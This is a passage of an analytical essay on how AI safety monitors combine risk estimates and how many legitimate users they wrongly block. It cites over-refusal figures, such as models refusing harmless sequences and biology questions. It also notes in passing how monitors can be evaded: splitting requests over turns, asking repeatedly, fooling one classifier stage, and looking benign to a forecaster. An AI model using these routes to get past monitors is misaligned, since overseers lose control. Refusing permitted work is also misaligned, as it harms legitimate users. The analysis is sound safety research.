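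Precautionary principles face the same difficulty. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, notes that all such principles require a threat to be minimally plausible, since otherwise any invented catastrophe would call for action. Above that minimum, Hopster requires less evidence the greater the possible harm. But a threat must meet the minimum first, however great the feared harm. Hopster's example is the fear that 5G phone networks cause disease, which justifies no precautions because no credible science supports it, even though the feared harm is enormous.

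### A likelihood floor

A likelihood floor is the minimum probability a branch must have to count. The monitor drops every branch below the floor and applies the worst-case rule to the rest.

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines such a floor for BOA, a tool that searches through what an agent might do on a given task. Developers and auditors use BOA to measure how safe an agent is, not as a monitor, and in the tests it took between two and six minutes per task on average. But a monitor could use the same definition to determine which branches to consider.

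A trajectory, in their terms, is the whole sequence of an agent's outputs and the responses it gets from its tools. A fixed cutoff would be useless because the probability of any exact text falls exponentially with its length, so even a perfectly ordinary page is extremely improbable word for word. Lin and colleagues therefore compare each trajectory with typical text of the same length. A trajectory of n tokens is within budget if

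its probability ≥ ε × L(n).

Here L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens the model writes, taken over trajectories sampled from the agent that are at least that long. The tool's user chooses the fraction ε. With ε = 0.001, a trajectory counts if it is at least a thousandth as likely as typical text of its length.

We can apply this to the standing example by treating each branch as a single text and assuming that all four have the same length. Sampling produces the coursework text 60% of the time, and that text has a probability of 0.60, so it contributes 0.60 × 0.60 to the average. Adding the other three gives L = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.0081 + 0.0001, or about 0.458. If ε is 0.02, the floor is 0.9%, so the thief's branch, at 1%, is included and the monitor blocks. If ε is 0.05, the floor is 2.3%, so the branch is excluded and the monitor answers. The decision depends on ε, and Lin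 and colleagues say only that it is typically much smaller than 1.

BOA's safety score is the share of the within-budget probability that falls on safe trajectories, not a worst-case score. In the example, it would be 0.99 with ε at 0.02 and 1 with ε at 0.05. BOA also returns the unsafe trajectories it finds.

The search can find harm that a single test run misses. Llama-3.1-70B had an average safety score of 0.88 on tasks that four models had all handled safely when they always chose the most likely next word. Lin and colleagues define the score as the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge labels safe. If each trajectory counts equally, 0.88 probably understates the model's safety, because the search is designed to find unsafe branches.

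### What could justify a particular floor?

An operator might set the floor at whatever depth the available computers can search. That is practical, but it makes the floor depend on hardware rather than danger.

Another approach is to set the floor at the break-even probability, which is calculated from the losses, and ignore branches below it. The floor would be 2% in the standing example and would fall as the harm grew, much as Hopster proposes for evidence. If there is only one harmful branch and refusing causes little loss, the monitor would then make the same decisions as one acting on expected harm, as Harsanyi would have predicted. With several harmful branches it would do worse. Suppose ten kinds of misuse each have a probability of 1% and a loss of 100. Answering then has an expected loss of 10, against 1.8 for blocking, but a 2% floor removes all ten branches, so the monitor answers.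 The same error can occur with one kind of misuse if it has many possible wordings, each with a probability below the floor.

A better argument for a floor is that it requires less knowledge than an average does. An operator may be confident that a branch is rarer than one in 10,000 without knowing whether it is one in 20,000 or one in a million. Hopster discusses the puzzle of how probabilities too unreliable to use in a calculation can still separate realistic threats from fanciful ones. Rough knowledge partly solves this, because it is enough to classify branches far above or far below the floor. It doesn't help with branches near the floor, which attackers have a reason to look for.

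The number of attempts that a service allows is a firmer basis for setting the floor for the model's own words, because a user cannot choose what the model writes but can ask again. If the service allows fifty attempts a day, a harmful reply with a probability of 1% will appear at least once on about 39% of the days on which someone uses all fifty. A reply with a probability of one in 10,000 will appear on about 0.5% of such days. The operator can decide which of these risks is tolerable and set the floor accordingly. The floor should be lower on a service where one person can open many accounts.

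This reasoning does not apply to the user's messages. A message that only one user in a million would send has a probability of 1 for the person who has decided to send it. A probability floor based on what users typically write would therefore exclude messages that an attacker can send at will.

### Who chooses the branch?

A simulator assigns each continuation a probability. That is reasonable for a student, whose next question is roughly a draw from the questions that students ask, but less so for a thief, who sends whatever seems most likely to work.

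A monitor can take account of this difference by treating the user's type as unknown. It assumes the worst about what a misuser would do, averages over what a legitimate user would do, and then weights the two results by the probability of each type:

expected loss = p × (greatest loss a misuser can bring about) + (1 − p) × (average loss with a legitimate user).

Suppose that a misuser who has received the password answer can either ask a vague follow-up question, which rarely opens the file and has an average loss of 10, or ask a series of precise questions, which has a loss of 100. A simulator trained on ordinary conversations gives the vague question a probability of 90%, so the average loss from a misuser is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. But a misuser who knows which method works will ask the precise questions, and the loss will be 100. The table compares the loss from answering with the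 loss from blocking under each rule.

| p | Average over all branches | Worst case for misusers, average across types | Worst case over all branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.19 v. 1.98: answer | 1.00 v. 1.98: answer | 100 v. 2: block |
| 5% | 0.95 v. 1.90: answer | 5.00 v. 1.90: block | 100 v. 2: block |
| 15% | 2.85 v. 1.70: block | 15.00 v. 1.70: block | 100 v. 2: block |

The break-even probability is 9.5% for the monitor that averages over all branches and 2% for the one that models user types. The pure worst-case monitor has no break-even probability. At p = 5%, the averaging monitor answers only because its forecast has nine in ten thieves choosing a method that rarely works.

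The middle column also avoids Harsanyi's objection. As p approaches zero, so does the expected harm from answering, so a one-in-a-billion chance that the user is a thief no longer determines the monitor's decision. A floor on the user's messages is also unnecessary. Because p already accounts for how rare misusers are, the monitor can consider everything a misuser can do.

The monitor should take the maximum only over what the misuser controls. In the earlier example of the roommate's file and the company's payroll, taking the worst case over both goals would set H at 910 for every misuser. But someone who wants to read a roommate's diary usually has no access to a payroll server and no interest in one. The monitor should take the worst case over the methods available for each goal, then average over the goals, which gives a loss of 100. It also should not assume that the user is a misuser.

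The method has two practical difficulties. Finding a misuser's best continuation takes a search, since ordinary sampling may never produce it, and a search that stops early will underestimate H. The monitor also needs an estimate of p, and an attacker can try to lower that estimate by looking benign to the forecaster. If the operator has no idea what p is and assumes the worst about it too, the monitor will block everyone again.

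### The Safety Game

In *Safety Game* (ICML 2026), Nguyen and Tran-Thanh build uncertainty about the user into a system that selects replies rather than forecasting how a conversation will continue. The system scores each candidate reply, including a safe fallback such as a refusal, for helpfulness and risk. In most of their tests, the scores come from asking the model itself whether a reply answers the question well and whether it is potentially harmful. The system then measures both scores relative to the fallback, so the fallback counts as zero help and zero extra risk.

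The system has to choose a reply, or a random mixture of replies, before it knows what kind of user it faces. In the formal game, a chance event decides how to value that choice. With probability 1/(β + 1) the user is benign and only helpfulness counts. With probability β/(β + 1) the user may be hostile, and the system pays a penalty if the extra risk exceeds a limit T. The value of the game is

max over mixtures, min over λ, of [helpfulness / (β + 1) − β × λ × (extra risk − T) / (β + 1)],

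where helpfulness and extra risk are averages over the mixture and λ lies between 0 and 1. The minimum is at λ = 0 when the extra risk is below T and at λ = 1 when it is above. The paper calls λ the system's own safety control, but the formula always gives it the value that is worst for the system, as an opponent would.

If β is large enough, the best mixture never exceeds the limit. The task is to find the mixture with the highest average helpfulness among those whose average extra risk is at most T. This is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that software can solve for each prompt.

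At that point β no longer affects the decision, which depends on T. β was also never an estimate of how many users are hostile. The experiments mostly set it to 10, which would mean that ten in eleven users are hostile. The Safety Game also gives each reply a single risk score, without modeling what a hostile user would do with the reply next. Its method is therefore closer to a limit on average risk than to the model of user types, although a look-ahead monitor could supply a risk score based on a hostile user's best continuation.

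A limit on the average risk of a mixture can allow individual replies that exceed it. Suppose T is 0.10 and the system has two possible replies: a general answer with a helpfulness of 4 and an extra risk of 0.05, and a full answer with a helpfulness of 10 and an extra risk of 0.40. A filter that rejects any reply above 0.10 leaves only the general answer. The linear program gives the full answer one time in seven and the general answer otherwise, which keeps the average risk at 0.10 and raises the average helpfulness from 4 to about 4.9. But a misuser who asks five times has a 54% chance of getting the full answer at least once, unless the system repeats its earlier choice. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest fixing the random seed or always returning the most heavily weighted reply, though they recommend this for reproducibility and not as a defense. In this example, the most heavily weighted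 reply is the general answer, so always returning it would remove the gain in helpfulness as well as the risk of giving the full answer.

The Safety Game was best in 14 of 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, counting two ties. The most informative comparison used SORRY-Bench, a collection of 440 unsafe instructions, each with sixteen ready-made replies that people had labeled as safe or unsafe. The best simple threshold selected a safe reply for 338 instructions, and the Safety Game for 419. Both used the same risk scores from the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B, so the difference must come from the selection rule. However, every instruction in the collection is unsafe, so the comparison doesn't measure the loss to legitimate users. In a separate test on ordinary requests, where all the candidate replies had similarly low risk, the two methods performed about equally.

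The Safety Game still needs good risk scores. When the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, judged its own replies, the method selected unsafe ones for 41.5% of the SORRY-Bench instructions, compared with 22.0% for the best alternative. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that the limit still holds if every risk score is within a known margin of error and the operator lowers T by twice that margin. The margin is doubled because the scores of both the reply and the fallback may be wrong. The operator must therefore know the maximum error, which a determined attacker may be able to increase.

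T is no better justified than ε in BOA. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tune it on a small sample for each task and say that choosing it without tuning remains an open problem. They also study only single replies. Because the limit applies to one prompt at a time, a user who splits a request over five turns could collect five replies that each stay just within the limit.

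## How many legitimate users does worst-case aggregation stop?

A monitor that compares the highest harm score with a threshold intervenes as soon as one branch crosses it. One mistake by the judge is therefore enough to stop a legitimate user, and the risk of a mistake grows with every branch and turn the judge scores.

Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless branches, meaning that it scores them above the threshold, and that its errors are independent. A legitimate user gets through a turn only if the judge makes no mistake on any of the N branches, which has a probability of 0.99^N. Over T turns,

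false positive rate = 1 − 0.99^(N × T).

| Branches per turn | One turn | Four turns | Ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 11% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 55% | 87% |
| 100 | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |

With twenty branches per turn, the monitor would stop more than half of legitimate users within four turns. The judge could wrongly flag only about one harmless branch in 20,000 if the monitor were to stop no more than 1% of legitimate users within ten turns.

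Averaging can keep these mistakes from stopping legitimate users. If a flagged branch counts as 1 and any other as 0, and the monitor blocks when the average of twenty branches exceeds 0.10, it takes three mistakes to stop a legitimate user. That happens on 0.1% of turns and in about 1% of ten-turn conversations. But the protection depends on the threshold. At the 2% break-even of the standing example, a single flagged branch raises the average to 0.05, so the averaging monitor blocks exactly as often as the worst-case one. For averaging to help there, the operator would have to sample more branches and allow for the judge's error rate, since even a harmless conversation has an expected average of 0.01.

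### Errors that branches share

Real errors are correlated because all twenty branches begin with the same conversation. If the word "crack" in the user's message misleads the judge on one branch, it will probably mislead the judge on many others. In the extreme case, the judge flags either all twenty branches or none, and the worst-case monitor stops only 1% of legitimate turns. Errors can also persist from turn to turn, because each new set of branches still contains the old messages. If they also persist completely, the monitor stops only 1% of legitimate ten-turn conversations. If errors are partly shared, it stops between 1% and 87% of these conversations.

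Suppose one legitimate conversation in ten touches on a sensitive subject, and the judge wrongly flags 9% of the branches in those conversations but only about 0.1% in the rest. The judge's overall error rate is still 1%. The worst-case monitor then stops 28% of ten-turn conversations instead of 87%, but it stops nearly everyone who raises a sensitive subject and a fifth of everyone else.

Shared errors also weaken the case for averaging. In the sensitive conversations, the average exceeds 0.10 on 27% of turns, compared with 85% for the maximum, but that still stops more than 95% of these users over ten turns. Averaging cancels out errors that differ between branches, but adding branches doesn't remove errors the judge makes because of the subject itself.

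The same problem affects monitors that check a reply as it grows. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of a false flag at each token, acting on any single flag would stop 95% of harmless 300-token replies. In most of their tests, Kavumba and colleagues count a reply as unsafe only after two unsafe predictions in a row, which would cut that figure to about 3%. The real improvement is probably much smaller, because consecutive checks cover text that differs by only one token and tend to produce the same mistake.

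### What happened when StreamGuard used the maximum

Kavumba and colleagues compared aggregation rules by training five versions of StreamGuard, their monitor for half-written replies. Each version used a different rule to combine the scores of the sampled endings into a training target: the mean, a variant called the beta mean, the median, the maximum or the minimum.

| Rule | Stopped in time | Stopped late | Missed | False positives | Output F1 |
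|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| Beta mean | 90.3% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 3.9% | 81.4 |
| Median | 90.1% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 81.2 |
| Maximum | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 79.0 |
| Minimum | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 80.9 |

The first three columns cover 813 unsafe replies. "Late" means after the end of the sentence that human or automatic labels mark as unsafe. The false positives come from harmless replies that closely resemble harmful ones. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of unsafe replies that the monitor catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The table gives the average over six test collections.

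Moving from the mean to the maximum catches 11 more of every 1,000 unsafe replies, but it also wrongly flags 23 more of every 1,000 harmless replies that are hard to recognize as harmless. With the standing example's losses, the change is worthwhile only if more than about 4% of replies are unsafe. If a late stop is as bad as a miss, that threshold drops to 1.8%. Both thresholds are probably too high for ordinary traffic, where harmless replies are easier to recognize.

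Only the maximum has a clearly higher false positive rate. The other four rules have rates of 3.9% to 4.8%, and repeated training runs varied by up to 0.6 percentage points. The minimum therefore provides much less protection, with little or no benefit to legitimate users.

The F1 results also depend on the test collection. Switching from the mean to the maximum lowers F1 from 77.8 to 71.2 on WildGuardTest but raises it slightly on SafeRLHF, from 69.2 to 69.8. The minimum beats the mean on three of the six collections, and most of its overall drop in F1 comes from SafeRLHF. Changing the simulator can change the miss rate more than switching to the maximum does. When a small Qwen model wrote all the endings, the version trained on the mean missed 7.8% of unsafe replies.

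The rise from 4.5% to 6.8% is much smaller than the calculation for twenty branches would suggest. One reason is that the rule affected only the training targets, so one badly judged ending has little influence on the single score that StreamGuard produces in use. Another is that all the sampled endings followed unsafe prompts, so a wrongly scored ending to a harmless prompt could never set the maximum. A monitor that took the maximum live, for every user, would probably stop more legitimate users than this experiment suggests.

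The experiment also tested forecasts of the rest of a reply, not of what a user will do over the next few turns. All five versions used a threshold of 0.5, so the results don't show which rule would catch the most at equal false positive rates.

### RECAST and false alarms in whole conversations

Lin, Qian and colleagues measured false alarms over whole conversations with RECAST, a forecaster that doesn't simulate branches. After each turn, a neural network relates the latest exchange to recent and older ones. It then estimates the probabilities that the first harmful reply will come one, two or three turns later, or not within three turns. RECAST adds the first three probabilities to get a risk score and raises a warning when the score passes a threshold.

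The monitor gave a warning before the first harmful reply in 88.3% of harmful conversations, on average 2.41 turns ahead, and a false alarm in 12.3% of harmless ones. Three simpler networks trained under the same setting anticipated almost as many harmful replies (86.1% to 87.4%) but gave false alarms in 17.9% to 22.8% of harmless conversations. Better forecasting can therefore reduce false alarms for legitimate users without missing more harm.

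RECAST's risk score is a probability, not a maximum, but a single turn above the threshold triggers a warning, so in effect it applies a worst-case rule over time. False alarms rise from 5.3% in conversations of up to three turns to 19.3% in those of eight or more. If errors were independent between turns, the per-turn rate that gives 5.3% over three turns would give 13.5% over eight and 19.6% over twelve. False alarms therefore seem to accumulate nearly as fast as independent errors would, though longer conversations may also be harder to judge. Longer conversations give the forecaster more evidence, and the share of failures it anticipates rises from 79.4% to 93.2%.

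The results vary even more by topic.

| Topic | Failures anticipated | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and hate | 85.3% | 2.4% |
| Chemical and biological harm | 77.1% | 4.5% |
| Financial crime | 87.8% | 14.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 83.3% | 15.1% |
| Physical harm | 88.6% | 16.5% |
| Sexual and child exploitation | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Privacy violation | 94.3% | 24.6% |

A question about password recovery would probably fall under cybersecurity or privacy, where the monitor interrupts between one in seven and one in four harmless conversations. Lin, Qian and colleagues conclude that a deployed system would need separate calibration for each topic.

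Ordinary conversations should produce fewer false alarms, because the harmless ones in this dataset were designed to be hard to tell from harmful ones. Lin, Qian and colleagues had language models rewrite harmful conversations to focus on prevention while keeping the same topic and vocabulary. In one pair about car theft, both versions discuss anti-theft technology for four turns, and RECAST gives both a risk of at most 0.11. At the fifth turn, the user in the harmful version asks about gaps between the defenses and the risk score jumps to 0.85, while the harmless version's score stays low.

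### A million conversations

Suppose a service has a million conversations, of which 100 are misuse. At its published rates, RECAST would flag about 88 of those 100 and about 123,000 harmless conversations, so only about one warning in 1,400 would be correct. For half of the warnings to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless conversation in 11,000.

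Ending the conversation at every warning does more harm than good under the standing example's losses. The 88 catches prevent a loss of 8,800, while the false alarms cause a loss of 246,000. Blocking on these warnings would make sense only if one misuse were at least 1,400 times as bad as one needless block. Help with a pathogen could easily be that bad, unlike help with opening a roommate's file.

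Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At a threshold of 0.7, RECAST anticipates 85.7% of failures and raises false alarms in 9.8% of harmless conversations. At 0.3, the figures are 91.8% and 18.6%. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 would catch about six more misusers and add 88,000 false alarms, or more than 14,000 for each additional misuser caught.

The estimate of 88 catches may also be optimistic. When Lin, Qian and colleagues used RECAST to stop live attacks on three models, the attacks' average success rate fell from 71.5% to 45.9%. That is a reduction of about 36%, far less than 88.3%. RECAST did worst against two attack methods absent from its training data, and more than half of those attacks still succeeded.

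### Rates from deployed classifiers

Published rates from working services are mostly lower. Those services use classifiers that judge text without simulating branches, so their rates show what operators will accept but not how a worst-case forecaster would perform.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains classifiers on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's public assistant. That is 19 more refusals in the sample, or 3,800 per million conversations. If misuse is rare, most of these extra refusals must be mistakes.

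*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later design with two stages. A simple classifier first reads the model's internal activity, and a stronger combination of classifiers forms the second stage. If both stages must flag an exchange to block it, the rule is the opposite of taking a maximum over branches, where any one flag is enough. For example, if the first stage wrongly flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those, the final false positive rate is 0.1%. However, a misuser then needs to fool only one stage to avoid being blocked.

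Anthropic chose a much more cautious setting for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions had no such fallback. The other sessions, fewer than 50,000 in a million, include correct interventions as well as mistakes.

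Rates vary widely around the average, depending on the use. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, while another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's documentation, gives a figure of 20.9% for trials on Terminal-Bench, where an agent carries out long tasks by typing commands. The length of the tasks may explain part of this, since an independent 1% chance at each step would produce a similar rate after 23 steps. The tasks may also look more like hacking than ordinary requests do.

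By September, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it refused 0% of harmless but sensitive prompts without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and 0.34% with the one used on Claude.ai. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% and 1.54%, respectively. These tests left out the production classifiers, which could still block requests that the model would have answered. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers have fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but are still more likely to fire than those on Claude Opus 5.

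Rates are also hard to compare because operators can count the same intervention differently. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) studied a detector for hidden instructions in the material an agent reads. The detector can allow the material, deny it or refer it to a human reviewer. If referrals count as flags, its false positive rate is 11.70% and it catches 94.77% of attacks. If only denials count, those figures fall to 1.51% and 0.80%. The lower false positive rate leaves out the referrals, which make up 68.5% of all traffic.

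### What a false positive costs

The most obvious harm to legitimate users is lost help. An outright refusal leaves them with nothing, while a fallback model can still complete some tasks. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for those that its safeguards sent to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much help users lost through the fallback.

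Delay affects all users, including those the monitor never flags. RECAST adds only about 48 milliseconds per turn, and the 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Simulating branches is much slower. Wang and colleagues' rebuilt honeypot needed several extra seconds per step for only three branches, and there is reason to sample many more for a worst-case monitor.

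Interventions can also damage trust. A refusal implies to the person locked out of their own tax records that the service suspects them of theft. Hiding the intervention avoids that insult but gives users reason to suspect that any weak answer was deliberate. Fable 5's safeguards against some AI development work at first took effect without notifying users. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologized and decided to make them visible after open-source researchers and AI safety experts objected. The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

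### Who bears the cost

A false positive rate of 1% could mean that the monitor stops one in a hundred of each user's conversations, or that it stops every conversation for one user in a hundred. Shared errors bring the result closer to the second case, because the judge repeatedly makes mistakes on the same subjects.

Security staff are especially likely to be wrongly blocked because their work resembles an attack. Anthropic says penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems, is part of security professionals' daily work, but expects Fable 5 to block it until there are better ways to identify legitimate users. Other tasks, such as fixing known flaws, reading logs and responding to a break-in, are meant to be allowed but can still trigger the classifier. A refusal during a break-in may do far more harm than the 2 units in the standing example.

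Defenses against other people's attacks also block some of these users' requests. In June, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic deliberately blocks requests that it considers probably harmless to be surer of stopping dangerous ones, and calls this a safety margin. This reasoning is close to the worst-case rule, though Anthropic still allows requests that look clearly safe.

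The margin was wider still in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic. The blocks affected people including students, clinicians and patients trying to understand lab results. An update in August reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%, but requests about professional biology research and drug development still trigger them. Part of the difficulty is that a request about drug development can look much like a request about poison. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom.

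Caution can even interfere with safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked language models to screen 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. A laboratory that needed every sequence checked would have to use a model that refuses less, even if that model were worse at screening.

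The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that critics of Fable 5's false positives compare the model with the wrong alternative. He says Anthropic would not have released it without cautious safeguards, so users would have had the weaker model for all their requests instead of about 5%. This is a good argument for releasing a capable model behind an overcautious monitor, but it is less helpful for choosing an aggregation rule, because an operator can often replace the maximum with a less strict rule and keep the service running.

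Legitimate users who are stopped too often may leave, which can raise the base rate of misuse. Suppose misuse makes up 1% of conversations on a service, false alarms drive away half of the legitimate users, and the misusers stay because they have more to gain. The base rate then rises to 1.98%, just above the standing example's break-even of 1.96%. A monitor acting on expected harm should now block users it was previously right to answer.

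## Does minimising regret block fewer legitimate users?

A worst-case monitor compares total losses, which can include harm that would happen whatever the monitor did. Minimax regret leaves that harm out. The regret of an action is its loss minus the loss of the best action available in the same state of the world:

regret(action, state) = loss(action, state) − lowest loss of any available action in that state.

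The monitor works out the greatest regret each action could have, then takes the action for which that number is smallest.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951 as a variant of Wald's. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) avoids the word "regret" because it suggests that people eventually find out what they should have done. An operator who blocks a user usually doesn't find out whether that user was a thief.

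In the running example, the best action in each state (answering a legitimate user or blocking a misuser) causes no loss, so each action's regret equals its loss. The maximum regret is 100 for answering and 2 for blocking, so the monitor blocks everyone, as it would under the worst-case rule. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that the two rules are equivalent only in special cases, mainly when the best attainable result is the same in every state.

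### When blocking prevents little harm

Suppose that a blocked misuser nearly always finds the same information elsewhere, so blocking still leaves a loss of 99.

| Action | Loss, legitimate user | Loss, misuser | Regret, legitimate user | Regret, misuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Block | 2 | 99 | 2 | 0 |

The worst-case rule selects blocking because 99 is less than 100. Minimax regret selects answering because its greatest regret is 1, compared with 2 for blocking.

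With only two actions, the monitor blocks if H, the harm that blocking prevents, is larger than C, the loss from blocking a legitimate user. A monitor acting on expected harm would make the same decision at p = 50%, so minimising regret amounts to treating every user as equally likely to be a thief or a student. This is why the monitor blocks everyone in the standing example. It would answer only if more than 98% of blocked misusers succeeded elsewhere, which would bring H below 2.

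Expected harm also counts only the harm that blocking prevents, and at p = 1% a monitor using it answers the user both when H is 100 and when H is 1. So regret improves on the worst-case rule here, but not on expected harm.

Giving unlikely states less weight makes the regret rule less strict. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) multiplies each regret by the degree to which its state belongs among the possibilities. If legitimate use has a degree of 1 and misuse 0.01, the maximum regret of answering in the standing example falls from 100 to 1, and the monitor answers. But the operator then has to choose a number for misuse, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

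Savage's version also allows random choices. When H is 1, the monitor would block one user in three at random, which keeps the expected regret at 2/3 whoever the user is. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives an equivalent formula for dividing a population between two medical treatments, and argues that dividing it limits the damage from either kind of mistake. This argument is weaker for a monitor, because a blocked misuser can try again.

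### Using a detector

Savage argues for minimizing regret rather than total losses because a rule based on total losses can ignore evidence. Suppose someone about to use a ladder realizes it may be defective. Throwing it away loses 1 unit in either case, while using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Because trusting a fallible test risks losing more than 1, a person who minimizes the greatest possible loss throws the ladder away no matter how many tests suggest it is sound, which Savage calls absurd.

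A worst-case monitor can ignore evidence in the same way. RECAST, the conversation forecaster described earlier, missed 11.7% of harmful conversations and falsely flagged 12.3% of harmless ones. Suppose a monitor can block everyone, answer everyone or block only the users RECAST flags, and doesn't choose among these options at random. The table gives the share of legitimate users it would block under each rule.

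| Rule | Blocking prevents a loss of 100 | Blocking prevents a loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 100% | 100% |
| Minimax regret | 100% | 12.3% |
| Expected harm at p = 1% | 12.3% | 0% |

When blocking prevents a loss of 1, following RECAST has a maximum regret of about 0.25, compared with 1 for answering everyone. The worst-case monitor does not use RECAST because any missed misuser raises the expected loss under misuse above 99. When blocking prevents a loss of 100, RECAST's misses produce a regret of 11.7, compared with 2 for blocking everyone. In that case, a monitor that minimizes regret would use a detector only if it missed fewer than 2% of misusers.

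So minimizing regret never blocks more legitimate users than the worst-case rule in these cases, but it blocks more than expected harm does.

### How much harm does blocking prevent?

Minimising regret favours answering when information is easy to find. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic's models should behave, also lists a reply's counterfactual impact as a factor to weigh. It says that telling a user which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas is probably fine, because the information is freely available and useful for safety. But it calls for more hesitation over detailed instructions for making such gases, even if the user could find them elsewhere. Regret doesn't capture that distinction unless the operator adds a separate loss for taking part in harm.

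Blocking may prevent nearly all the harm from rare, dangerous help, such as solving a problem that has stopped someone from growing a pathogen. The regret of answering is then enormous, so the monitor blocks even if almost everyone who asks is a vaccine researcher.

Between these extremes, the operator has to estimate what misusers would achieve without the reply. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. With so few successes, groups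 of this size could not reliably show whether the models helped. A later analysis that pooled results across tasks estimated that the models multiplied the completion rate by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

That interval is wide enough to leave a monitor's decision open. Suppose misusers succeed 6.6% of the time without a model, and each success causes a loss of 100. Answering would then add 2.1 units of harm at the central estimate, but anywhere from −2.0 to 8.9 across the interval. A monitor that minimises regret blocks when the added harm exceeds 2. If the operator considers the whole interval plausible, the monitor compares 8.9 with that threshold and blocks, because the rule is based on the greatest regret. Uncertainty about how much harm blocking prevents therefore makes the monitor more likely to block.

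Tests on a computer can give a very different estimate. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Answering questions correctly is easier than keeping cells alive, so this result probably overstates how much the models help with physical work. However, both studies used models that are now well out of date.

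Misusers also differ in what alternatives they can use if they are blocked. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, less than a year behind the leading closed ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), open-weight models' safeguards are easier to remove, but many users lack the skill or incentive to remove them. A block may therefore stop a curious teenager while causing an organized group little trouble. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the groups OpenAI caught increasingly seemed to use several AI models. That makes switching easier, although a group may use each model for a different job.

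Sometimes blocking only delays harm, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. For example, refusing to explain a software flaw is more useful if a fix will arrive next week. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the delay as a race between defenders and adversaries. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of 0.5 per year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4 per year, the defenders have about an 11% chance of finishing first within a year.

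### When every service points to the others

When each operator measures harm against what is already available, their choices can combine to produce a bad result. Suppose two services offer equally good help, and a misuser blocked by one goes to the other. If the second service answers, blocking at the first prevents a loss of only 1, so by this measure the first should answer too. The second service can reason the same way. But if both blocked, they might prevent the full loss of 100. Expected harm has the same weakness, because it also counts only what one operator's block prevents.

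*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a version of this problem across the industry. Developers compare the added risk from a new model with different baselines, such as their own previous models or competitors' models, and total risk can grow without any single comparison showing it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore warns against comparing a model only with other available models. An operator could instead calculate H as if comparable services also blocked, but it would then refuse more students today for a benefit that depends on what other companies do.

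### An unused option can change the decision

The main objection to minimax regret is that the choice between two actions can depend on a third action that the monitor never takes. For example, the monitor in the earlier case, where blocking leaves a loss of 99, might have the option to suspend the user's account as well. Suspension would cause a loss of 12 if the user is legitimate and leave a loss of 90 if the user is a misuser.

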